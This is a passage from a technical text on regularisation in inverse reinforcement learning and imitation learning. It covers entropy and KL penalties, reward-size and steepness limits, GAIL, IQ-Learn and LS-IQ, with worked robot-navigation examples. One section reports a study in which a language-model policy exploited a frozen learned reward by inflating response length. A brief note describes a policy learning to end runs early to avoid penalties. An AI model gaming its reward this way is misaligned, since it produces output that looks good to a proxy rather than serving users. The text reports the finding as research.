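The choice of $\Omega$ changes how the policy treats poor actions. Tsallis entropy can give them zero probability, which softmax never does. One common version is $\tfrac12\big(1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2\big)$. In the gravel example with $g=3$, weighting this version by $\tau$ gives the gravel route a probability of $\tfrac12+1/\tau$, capped at 1. The robot always takes the gravel for any $\tau$ up to 2, and at $\tau=4$ it does so 75 per cent of the time. The average cost at $\tau=4$ is 4.50, which is lower than with softmax at the same $\tau$, although equal values of $\tau$ don't represent equal strengths of penalty. The drawback is that when the other route has zero probability, the robot never tries it, which is unhelpful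 if the reward for that route is wrong.

Tsallis entropy has a parameter $q$, where $q=1$ gives ordinary entropy and $q=2$ gives the version above. For one-dimensional Gaussian policies, Jeon and colleagues show that a larger $q$ requires the policy to match the average and spread of the expert's actions more closely. With few demonstrations, the policy could then also match random variation in the sample more closely.

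These regularisers do not make the reward more transferable. The reward $\tau\log\pi^E$ encodes how likely the expert is to take each action in each state, so it is unreliable when the dynamics change. Potential shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all of these regularisers, so the policy still does not identify a unique reward.

### Staying close to a cloned policy

Entropy in effect pulls the policy towards choosing at random. A KL penalty pulls it towards a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead, often one cloned from the demonstrations. Maximising $\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives

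$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}.$$

With a uniform reference policy, this is the softmax policy again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the penalty keeps a policy in the region where the learned reward is reasonably reliable. It also points out that if the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the regularised policy does too, however good the action is.

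Whether the pull helps depends on whether the clone or the reward is more trustworthy. If the reward is right ($g=3$) but the clone takes the floor nine times out of ten, the regularised policy at $\tau=1$ takes the gravel with a probability of only 0.45, and the average cost is 5.10, against 4.24 with entropy alone. If instead the clone takes the gravel nine times out of ten and the learner wrongly believes that $g=10$, the cost at $\tau=4$ is 4.56, against 5.55 with entropy alone.

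A clone also gives answers in states that the demonstrations never reached, and those answers are close to arbitrary. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a clone that avoids this when states and actions are few enough to count. If the expert was in state $s$ on $N(s)$ occasions and took action $a$ on $N(s,a)$ of them, and there are $A$ actions, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}.$$

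Every action has a nonzero probability. With four actions, if the expert made the same choice on all 16 visits to a state, that choice gets a probability of 0.85. In an unvisited state, each action gets 0.25, so the KL penalty becomes an ordinary entropy bonus.

The same paper bounds the value lost relative to the best policy by

$$\varepsilon_E+\varepsilon_{RL}+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

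Here $\varepsilon_E$ is the expert's shortfall, $\varepsilon_{RL}$ is the error left by the reinforcement learning, and the divergence is summed over a whole trajectory. If the divergence is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_{RL}$ is 0.1, then $\tau=0.2$ adds at most 0.1. Since the clone's divergence shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, the suitable $\tau$ grows in proportion to $n$. With few demonstrations, the pull towards the clone should therefore be *less* strong, because the clone is less accurate. More demonstrations also make training faster, because the bound on the number of practice runs falls as $1/n$.

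That theory assumes that the learner observes the true reward or estimates it from people's comparisons of trajectories. In IRL, the reward and the clone are learned from the same demonstrations, so both pick up the same chance patterns. If no demonstration passes on the right of the table, the learned reward for that route will be low and the clone will rarely take it, so the penalty won't correct the error.

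The strength of the pull towards demonstrated actions can also vary from state to state. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) trains several networks to estimate action values and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In one version, the weight on imitating a demonstrated action is the estimated probability that it is better than the policy's own choice. If the demonstrated action's estimated value is higher by 1 unit and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.76; with standard deviations of 0.25, it is above 0.99. Across eight simulated robotics tasks, the largest gain was in block stacking, where the success rate was 0.920, compared with 0.064 for an existing method after the same amount of practice. Here too the learner was given the reward. If the reward were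 inferred, the networks' estimates could agree and still be wrong.

### A KL penalty in a language model trained by IRL

Researchers can test KL-regularised IRL directly on language models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, is behavioural cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that IRL can keep the same objective and also require the policy to be optimal for some reward.

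In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on responses that a stronger model had written for adults or children. They described each response by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish these demonstrations from the model's own responses and used its score as the reward. They then trained the policy on this reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference. Another language model judged the trained model's responses against the original model's. The table leaves out ties.

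| Demonstrations | Cloning only | IRL only | Cloning, then IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |

IRL alone did worse than cloning when both used 4,000 demonstrations and better when both used 500, though the confidence intervals with 500 overlap slightly. Cloning followed by IRL had the highest win-rate at both sizes.

The KL penalty did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward. When the researchers froze the reward after cloning, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier scored longer responses as more expert, and by the end it usually rated the policy's responses above the expert's. The win-rate was 58.1 per cent, well below that of cloning alone. Refitting the classifier to the policy's recent responses kept the length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8 per cent win-rate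 in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving a win-rate of 83.7 per cent even with a frozen reward.

The frozen and refitted runs both used a KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, only that it was not enough. This is likely because a language model already gives reasonable probability to somewhat longer responses, so the policy can drift towards them with only a small penalty. The demonstrations and judgements were both model-generated, which may have favoured a certain style.

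### How fast the error falls with more demonstrations

Earlier analyses of IRL gave error bounds that fall as $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of demonstrations $n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a $1/n$ rate for the reward's weights, and this rate also holds for the learned policy's behaviour. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations therefore cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half.

They measure the error in behaviour by the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, $\mathbb P^E$, and the learned policy's, $\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}$. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, it satisfies

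$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb P^{E}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{\hat\pi})\;\lesssim\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb P^{E}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{\pi_\star})+\frac{d_\star}{\tau n}.$$

The best permitted reward would produce the policy $\pi_\star$, so adding demonstrations does not remove the first term on the right. The number $d_\star$ measures how noisy the demonstrations' feature totals are relative to the curvature of the objective. When the dynamics are deterministic and some permitted reward explains the expert exactly, $d_\star$ equals the temperature $\tau$ times the number of features $d$. The temperature then cancels, and for large $n$ the divergence averages about $d/(2n)$. With six features and 30 demonstrations, that is 0.1.

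The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights.
- The temperature is above zero, and the learner can compute the softmax policy for any candidate reward, which takes a known environment.
- Every direction of change in the weights affects behaviour, which rules out the gravel-free room.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which rises as the objective gets flatter.

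The demonstrations need not cover every state. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. The work is purely theoretical, and its authors call for experiments to test how well the rates hold in practice.

A $1/n$ rate for this divergence is not a $1/n$ rate for lost reward. Foster and colleagues showed that, for an expert who chooses at random, a cloned policy's loss of value is at most of order

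$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R_{\max}\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

again leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect long-run value. It is zero if the expert only randomises between equally good actions, such as passing the table on either side when both ways are equally short. Otherwise the first term dominates once $n$ is large, and they proved that this slow rate is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can question the expert during training. A softmax expert with $\tau>0$ does sometimes choose worse actions, so the slow term usually applies to the very experts that entropy-regularised IRL assumes.

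### How IRL relates to maximum likelihood

Cloning with the logarithmic loss is a form of maximum likelihood, since it picks the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. One can fit a reward the same way, by choosing the one whose softmax policy makes those actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relate this to the min-max objective through an identity for each trajectory:

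$$\underbrace{J^\star(r)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}}+\sum_t\delta_t=-\tau\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t).$$

$J^\star(r)$ is the best achievable total of reward and entropy under $r$, and $\pi_r$ is the softmax policy for $r$. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better the next state turned out than the average for that action. These differences average to zero over unlimited data, so the two methods agree in that limit. They also agree on any finite sample if the dynamics are deterministic, because every $\delta_t$ is then zero.

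Maximum likelihood and the min-max loss can give different results on a slippery floor. If the robot skids towards a wall in several demonstrations, the likelihood depends only on the actions the expert chose. The min-max loss compares feature totals, which include the time spent near the wall, so the learned reward may wrongly favour being near walls. Maximum likelihood avoids this noise, but it is generally a non-convex problem when the dynamics are random, so an algorithm may get stuck in a poor solution. The min-max problem stays convex. It is not known whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this case.

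The two researchers also proved that min-max IRL gives the same result as cloning with a given policy class if the permitted rewards are exactly the functions $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for policies $\pi$ in that class. IRL's statistical advantage over cloning therefore comes from restricting the reward, and an unrestricted reward network has no such advantage built in.

### When IRL is worth its cost

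When the expert's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d$ features, cloning's error in the distribution of trajectories shrinks as $d/n$, the same rate as IRL's. IRL needs fewer demonstrations when a simple reward produces a complicated policy. In the gravel example, the reward has one unknown number, but the best route depends on the layout of each room, and a cloned policy would have to learn that dependence from examples. Cloning is the better choice when the policy has a simple form and no permitted reward would produce it.

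IRL also requires long, repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which are easiest to justify when the robot will face new layouts or dynamics. IRL is less useful if the robot will stay in the expert's environment and a clone already does well there. The language-model results suggest cloning first, then running IRL from the clone, and keeping the new policy only if it beats the clone on tests that don't rely on the learned reward.

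### Penalising sensitivity to inputs

The penalties so far act on the policy's action probabilities in each state. If a policy reacts to irrelevant details, it can help to penalise how much its actions change with the input. The usual approach is to penalise the size of the policy's Jacobian $J(s)$, the matrix that gives the rate at which each part of the action changes with each part of the input.

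Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, found that such norm penalties often did worse than plain cloning. This is because the penalties weaken useful responses along with useless ones. If a cup moves by 1 cm, a hand reaching for it should also move by 1 cm, but a penalty that halves every response leaves the hand 0.5 cm short.

Their alternative requires similar states to ignore the *same* changes in the input. At each training step, the algorithm

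1. computes $J(s)^{\top}J(s)$ for every state in the batch;
2. groups each state with the seven others whose actions depend on the most similar directions in the input;
3. averages the matrices in each group and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of the average;
4. penalises the share of sensitivity that falls outside the leading $m$ directions, where $m$ is the number of action dimensions:

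$$\frac{\sum_{j>m}\lambda_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The penalty is zero if every state in a group responds to the same $m$ directions, however strong the responses are. Because the penalty is a share, shrinking all the responses by the same factor does not change it.

In one simulation, a network had to move a point to a goal, and its input included irrelevant random numbers. As the input grew from 8 to 32 dimensions, the point's final distance from the goal rose from 0.5 to 7.4 with plain cloning, but only from 0.2 to 0.9 with the structured penalty. Both norm penalties did worse than plain cloning at every input size. In a harder version, where the irrelevant inputs tracked the goal during training but not in the test, the structured penalty cut the error from 7.0 to 3.2.

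The gains were less consistent in a simulated drone landing. With 700 demonstrations, the structured penalty raised a simple network's success rate from 88.4 to 98.8 per cent, but with 100 or 300 it did not improve on plain cloning. For diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, the penalty helped at every dataset size from 25 to 100 demonstrations. When the researchers added the positions of three other drones to the input, the penalty no longer helped (80.9 per cent success, against 82.2 for plain cloning).

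They also trained a robot arm to close a coffee maker, stack cubes and push a pot, starting from 25 to 50 human demonstrations per task. Each method had 20 trials per task and condition. With no distracting objects, the structured penalty and plain cloning succeeded about equally often (75.0 and 73.3 per cent), while a norm penalty succeeded in 25.0 per cent of trials. When three pieces of fruit were added and their positions included in the input, the structured penalty succeeded in 56.7 per cent of trials and plain cloning in 18.3 per cent. The norm penalty did better than plain cloning in the coffee-maker task when 1 mm of noise was added to the object positions. It succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for plain cloning and 50 per cent for the structured penalty, but each method had only ten trials in that comparison.

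All these policies were trained by behavioural cloning, so the results are only indirect evidence about IRL, where the penalty would be added to the policy's loss during reinforcement learning. Their inputs were lists of positions and angles, and the method remains untested on camera images, where the brittleness of deep IRL policies has mostly been observed. The penalty also made training five to six and a half times slower. A quicker first step is to use one of the study's measurements, which compares how far the commanded hand position moves when a relevant object is shifted by 1 cm in the input and when an irrelevant one is. If the two responses are similar, the policy is responding to the wrong things, and reducing its sensitivity uniformly is unlikely to fix that.

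## Penalising the size and steepness of the learned reward

A policy learns little from a bad reward, however well it is regularised. A flexible reward function, such as a neural network, can memorise a small set of demonstrations by giving a high reward to the recorded states and actions and a low reward to everything else. Penalising the size of the reward, or how steeply it changes between similar states, makes memorising harder.

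### How an unpenalised reward stops teaching

Suppose a robot arm is learning to reach for a cup from five demonstrations. Hand position is continuous, so the learner almost never passes through the exact positions recorded. A reward of $+M$ at those positions and $-M$ everywhere else therefore separates expert from learner perfectly, and the min-max objective keeps improving as $M$ grows. But the learner receives $-M$ whether its hand is 1 cm from the cup or at the far end of the table, so the reward doesn't help it learn to move closer.

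In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) often saw this unbounded growth when they trained neural-network costs on small batches of trajectories, unless they also added the demonstrations to the trajectories used for comparison.

A simple check for memorising is to hold back one or two demonstrations while training the reward. If the reward is much higher on the training demonstrations than on the held-back ones, it has memorised the training recordings. With very few demonstrations, the check is worth repeating with different ones held back.

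### The penalty determines which distance the policy minimises

Let $\psi(r)$ be a penalty on the reward. Adding it to the min-max objective gives

$$\min_r\max_\pi\Big[\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle-\langle r,\hat\mu^E\rangle+\tau H(\pi)+\psi(r)\Big].$$

If $\psi$ is convex, the order of the minimum and maximum can be swapped. The policy then minimises $d_\psi(\pi)-\tau H(\pi)$, where

$$d_\psi(\pi)=\max_r\Big[\langle r,\hat\mu^E-\mu^\pi\rangle-\psi(r)\Big].$$

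This $d_\psi$ measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), so choosing a penalty on the reward amounts to choosing a distance between occupancies. With no penalty and no limit on the reward, the policy must match the demonstrations' occupancy exactly. In a large environment, a few trajectories miss most state-action pairs, so the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs just because the demonstrations don't include them.

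Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, and Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out the distances for several other penalties.

| Limit or penalty on the reward | Distance the policy minimises |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between average feature totals |
| Reward stays between $-R$ and $R$ | Total variation, which adds up the differences pair by pair |
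| Reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance | Earth mover's (Wasserstein-1) distance |
| GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Squared reward, averaged over the expert's occupancy | $\chi^2$ divergence, which can be infinite |
| Squared reward, averaged over expert and learner equally | A $\chi^2$ divergence with an upper limit |

GAIL's penalty leads to training with a classifier, called the discriminator, that estimates the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the expert. The learner receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$. For a reward $r$ on an expert pair, the penalty changes the contribution to the objective from $r$ to $\log(1-e^{-r})$, which never exceeds zero. At $r=3$ this contribution is within about 0.05 of its limit, so raising the reward further adds little.

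However, the reward grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. It is 2.3 at $D=0.9$ and 6.9 at $D=0.999$. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes how a discriminator that becomes overconfident early in training can give poor actions near-perfect scores, causing reward spikes that make training unstable. One remedy is to clip outlying rewards. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a language model by limiting each token's reward to a fixed range.

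Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance at every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. These results show that GAIL needs few demonstrations, but all the tests took place in the expert's own environment, so they don't show whether its policies would still work if the dynamics changed.

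### The quadratic penalty worked through

Let a state-action pair make up a share $p$ of the expert's occupancy and a share $q$ of the learner's. Take a penalty of $c/2$ times the squared reward, averaged over an equal mixture of the two. The reward $r$ for this pair then contributes

$$(p-q)\,r-\frac c4\,(p+q)\,r^2$$

to the distance. Setting the slope to zero gives the best reward,

$$r=\frac{2(p-q)}{c\,(p+q)},$$

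which always lies between $-2/c$ and $2/c$. Suppose the expert divides its time between two pairs in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, while the learner spends half its time on each. With $c=1$, the rewards are $0.8/1.4=0.57$ and $-0.8/0.6=-1.33$. They push the learner towards the first pair, and both reach zero once it matches the expert.

The table compares this reward with GAIL's and with the reward learned under a penalty of $c/2$ times the squared reward, applied only to the expert's pairs. The last two rows cover the cases where only the expert or only the learner visits the pair.

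| Expert's share $p$ | Learner's share $q$ | Penalty on both, $c=1$ | Penalty on expert only, $c=1$ | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −4.00 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −2 | no lower limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no upper limit |

Penalising the reward only on the expert's pairs lets it fall without limit wherever the expert never goes. Garg and colleagues derived their method with that penalty but used the mixture for continuous actions, where the original was unstable. Al-Hafez and colleagues later explained that the mixture works better because it keeps both the distance and the best reward within fixed limits.

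### States that the demonstrations miss

The third row of the table shows the main weakness of the quadratic penalty. If the learner visits a state that appears in no demonstration, then $p=0$ and the reward is $-2/c$, the lowest value possible, however rarely the learner goes there and however acceptable the expert would find the state. GAIL's reward is also at its lowest there, which is zero.

In the earlier example, the expert passes a table on the right one time in ten. If the learner does so one time in a hundred, the reward computed from the expert's true occupancy at $c=1$ would be $+1.64$ on the right-hand side, encouraging the learner to go there more often. But five demonstrations may well all show the left side, and the reward on the right is then $-2$.

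Raising $c$ shrinks every reward by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If the reward is otherwise unrestricted, the policy depends only on the product $c\tau$, because multiplying the whole objective by $c$ gives a distance that does not depend on $c$, minus $c\tau H(\pi)$. A stronger penalty on the reward therefore has the same effect on the policy as a higher temperature. When all the demonstrations pass on the left and the pass is treated as a single choice, the learner passes on the right as follows.

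| $c\tau$ | Probability of passing on the right |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 22% |

A product of 0.5 happens to restore the expert's true frequency. But it would also send the robot to the right in one run out of ten if the expert always avoided that side because of a cable on the floor. The five demonstrations would look the same in both cases, so they cannot show which setting is correct.

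In the gravel example, the outcome depends on the type of penalty. A penalty on the reward's parameters, which include the cost of gravel $g$, again favours the smallest value of $g$ that fits. If $g$ can be any value from 0 up, the smallest is 0, and the robot crosses the gravel.

Suppose instead that the learner practises in a room with gravel, the demonstrations still come from a room without it, and the builder uses the quadratic penalty on both occupancies. The learner sometimes steps on the gravel and the expert never does, so gravel gets a reward of $-2/c$. A policy trained on the frozen reward crosses the gravel if $2/c$ is below 5, or $c$ is above 0.4, and otherwise keeps to the floor. Whether the policy crosses therefore depends on a value of $c$ chosen to keep training stable, although there is no evidence of which route the expert would prefer.

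### One function instead of two: IQ-Learn and LS-IQ

Adversarial training is often unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. IQ-Learn avoids this by learning a single function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of each action. The softmax formula turns $Q$ into a policy and a state value $V$, and the reward follows from

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

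Substituting these into the min-max objective removes the inner search for a policy. With a suitable convex penalty, the remaining objective is concave in $Q$ and has a single maximum when $Q$ can be any function. This guarantee no longer holds when $Q$ is a neural network, but with finitely many actions there is still only one objective to optimise. For continuous actions, IQ-Learn also trains a policy network to approximate the softmax policy.

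With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. For a hopping robot, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.99. However, *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the record of IQ-Learn and similar methods as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better.

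Garg and colleagues also point out that the recovered reward depends on the dynamics. The $V(s')$ term in the formula reflects everything that happens after the next state in the training environment, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the reward would still work on, say, a slippery floor.

LS-IQ keeps the single function $Q$ and makes fuller use of the quadratic penalty. Completing the square in the objective for one pair gives

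$$(p-q)r-\frac c4(p+q)r^2=-\frac c4\Big[p\Big(r-\frac2c\Big)^2+q\Big(r+\frac2c\Big)^2\Big]+\frac{p+q}{c}.$$

Learning the reward is thus a least-squares problem with a target of $2/c$ on the expert's pairs and $-2/c$ on the learner's. This also limits the long-run values, which must lie between −200 and 200 when $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. LS-IQ therefore clips the values it uses as training targets to that range. It also replaces the moving target for the expert's actions with a fixed value of 200.

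The same reasoning reveals a fault in how IQ-Learn handles runs that end early, for example when a robot falls over. IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to everything after the end. If the learner is getting about −2 per step, ending the run is worth much more than continuing, so the policy may learn to end it. LS-IQ treats the reward as continuing forever after the end, which gives the learner's failed runs a value of −200. In a small test, a point had to reach a goal without touching an area that ended the run. IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, while the corrected method succeeded.

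Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with GAIL, IQ-Learn and other methods on simulated walking tasks with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations. LS-IQ matched or outperformed all of them. The fixed target for the expert made a large difference, although the team could justify it only intuitively. A penalty that includes the learner's occupancy also changes the policy's objective, from $r$ to $r+\tfrac c4r^2$, but correcting for this had little effect in their experiments.

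### Limiting how steeply the reward changes

A limit on size still allows a reward of $+2$ at the recorded hand positions and $-2$ a millimetre away. A limit on steepness rules this out by requiring

$$|r(x)-r(y)|\le K\,\|x-y\|$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $y$. A function with this property is called Lipschitz, with constant $K$.

Suppose the expert's hand is at the cup and the learner's is 3 cm away. If only the reward's range is limited, the rewards for the two positions can differ as much at 1 mm as at 3 cm, so moving closer may not increase the learner's reward. If the reward can change by at most 1 per centimetre, the two rewards can differ by at most 3, and this limit falls steadily as the hand approaches the cup. This gives the learner a reason to move in the right direction even before it reaches a recorded state.

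Builders have several ways to impose the limit. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the oldest, which clips every weight of the network to a fixed interval, as crude and a possible cause of unstable training. A gradient penalty instead adds a term such as

$$c\;\mathbb E_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla r(\hat x)\|-1\big)^2\Big],$$

where the points $\hat x$ lie between expert and learner samples. It pushes the slope towards 1 at those points but guarantees nothing elsewhere. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can stretch a distance between inputs. If the activation functions don't stretch distances either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

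A smooth reward is inaccurate where the right reward changes sharply. With a limit of 1 unit per centimetre, a 10-unit drop at the edge of a table has to spread over at least 10 cm, so the robot may keep too far from the edge or go too near it. The effect of the limit also depends on how the inputs represent distance. If distance is measured in pixels, images of a standing cup and a tipped cup may be close together, and the limit then keeps their rewards close too. A reward that varies smoothly with position may also give an unvisited patch of gravel roughly the same reward as the floor beside it, which is another guess about $g$.

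### How much the choice of penalty matters

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, concluded that limiting the local steepness of the reward was indispensable for adversarial methods that reuse old experience. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a much larger comparison, did not support this conclusion. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied more than 50 design choices. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner saw only every twentieth state-action pair from them.

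Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, matching dropout and weight decay, two standard supervised learning methods that Orsini's team had not seen in earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, which included those Blondé's team had relied on most, no penalty helped more than slightly. Penalties mattered more for a humanoid and for a five-fingered hand that had to open a door or hammer a nail.

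The learning rate explains some of the disagreement. Without an explicit penalty, the discriminator did best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, more than a hundred times lower than the best rate for training the policy. A discriminator that learns so slowly has less opportunity to memorise the demonstrations. An experiment that adds a penalty but keeps an unsuitable learning rate can therefore make the penalty look essential, whereas Orsini and colleagues had varied both.

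Human demonstrations, available for only two of the tasks, benefited more from regularisation than those produced by a trained policy. They also called for smaller discriminator networks and lower learning rates, probably because a person's habits are easier to overfit. For someone working with human data, the following are reasonable starting points from the study:

- a discriminator with a single hidden layer, and fewer units than for synthetic data;
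- spectral normalisation, or a gradient penalty with $c=1$;
- if using dropout instead, rates of 50 per cent on the inputs and 75 per cent on the hidden layer;
- a low discriminator learning rate, tuned together with the penalty.

The study scored agents by how quickly and how well they learned in the expert's environment, and it did not test altered dynamics. Its ranking is therefore a guide to stable training, but it may not show which methods make policies less brittle. The methods are still in use. Chirra and colleagues used a gradient penalty by default, and *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) builds its reward from a function that must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

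### Structured costs and smaller steps

Finn and colleagues argued that the usual penalties on the size of a cost function's parameters are too weak for neural networks on real robots. They added two penalties on the learned cost, one for general use and one for tasks with a definite end, such as placing a dish in a rack. Their method improves the policy and the cost together, using the policy's trajectories to refine the cost. When a task is too complex to learn a cost that holds everywhere from a few demonstrations, they suggest keeping the learned policy, which may do the task well even if the cost could not be used to train a new policy successfully.

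Han, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), limit how far the reward can move in each update. The new reward corresponds to the policy that minimises

$$\eta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi^E)+(1-\eta)\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{now}}),$$

where $\hat\pi^E$ is the current estimate of the expert's policy, $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's, and $D$ is a Bregman divergence. With a small step size $\eta$, one unreliable estimate cannot move the reward far. If $\eta$ shrinks as $4/(t+1)$ over updates $t$, the expected error falls in proportion to the inverse of the number of updates. The method beat the adversarial algorithm of Jeon and colleagues in 30 of 32 configurations of simulated robot tasks.

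Small steps average out errors that vary from one update to the next. But if every demonstration passes the table on the left, every estimate has the same error, and the method converges to it.

### Penalising reward and policy together

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed what a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty on the policy achieve in combination. Their objective is

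$$\max_r\min_\pi\;J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\pi)-\frac c2\Big[\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[r^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^2]\Big].$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's total reward minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, which may be a clone of the expert. The last two averages are of squared rewards summed over all the steps of a run, and $\omega$ sets how the penalty is split between expert and learner. Setting $\omega=\tfrac12$ gives the same mixture as in LS-IQ.

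Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, repeats four steps for $K$ practice runs:

1. Replace the current reward $r$ by $r+\tfrac c2(1-\omega)r^2$, which accounts for the part of the penalty that depends on the learner.
2. Estimate action values from all earlier runs, adding a bonus for actions whose values are still uncertain.
3. Form the KL-regularised policy from these values and run it once.
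4. Update the reward from this run and the demonstrations, limiting the step more strictly as data accumulate.

The result is a random choice among the $K$ policies, made afresh at the start of each run. With $n$ demonstrations and fixed $c$, $\tau$ and $\omega$, the gap that remains in the objective is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac1K+\frac1n,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the complexity of the reward and value functions. The gap measures how much further a better reward or a better policy could still move the objective. Earlier guarantees for adversarial imitation with general function classes, which concerned the unregularised loss of value, fell only as $1/\sqrt K$ and $1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case.

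The faster rate comes from the curvature that the penalties add. In the quadratic example, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimate of $p-q$ shifts the best reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but lowers the objective by only $\varepsilon^2/(c(p+q))$, because the curve is flat at its peak. Sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so this loss shrinks as $1/n$. The KL penalty has the same effect on errors in the action values. The algorithm reuses the same demonstrations in every run, so its rewards are not independent of the sample. The proof handles this by bounding the sampling error for all pairs of rewards at once.

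Weak penalties make the bound worse because the term for the demonstrations contains the factor $(1+c\omega)^2/(c\omega)$, which is 4 at $c=2$ and $\omega=\tfrac12$ but 102 at $c=0.02$ and the same $\omega$. The required number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the task's length, but the bound on practice runs grows with the fifth power of the length, so a task twice as long could need 32 times as many practice runs. The theorem assumes that the learner's class of value functions can represent the updated values for every permitted reward. The paper includes no experiments.

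The bound applies to the regularised objective, but a builder cares about regret under the true reward, which also includes the bias that the penalties introduce. Zhou and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict the slower rates that Foster and colleagues proved unavoidable for experts who act at random. If the bias is proportional to $\tau$ and the error from practice is proportional to $1/(\tau K)$, their sum is smallest when $\tau$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, and that sum also falls only as $1/\sqrt K$.

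The gap also applies to the environment where the learner practised, so a small gap there does not protect against new dynamics. Zhou and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty does not make the reward smooth, because it limits the reward's size but allows abrupt changes between neighbouring states. A builder who needs to limit both size and steepness can add a steepness penalty to the quadratic one. Garg and colleagues found the steepness penalty alone hard to stabilise on complex tasks, and report that the combination is still convex and more stable.

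## Training a reward to hold up in new situations

Penalising the reward's size or steepness makes memorising the demonstrations harder, but doesn't ensure that the reward can be used to train a useful policy in a new environment. Other methods address this more directly. They change the reward's training objective, keep only what different demonstrators share, shorten the planning horizon, or use demonstrations of related tasks. Only the related-task demonstrations can add evidence about a preference that the existing ones don't show.

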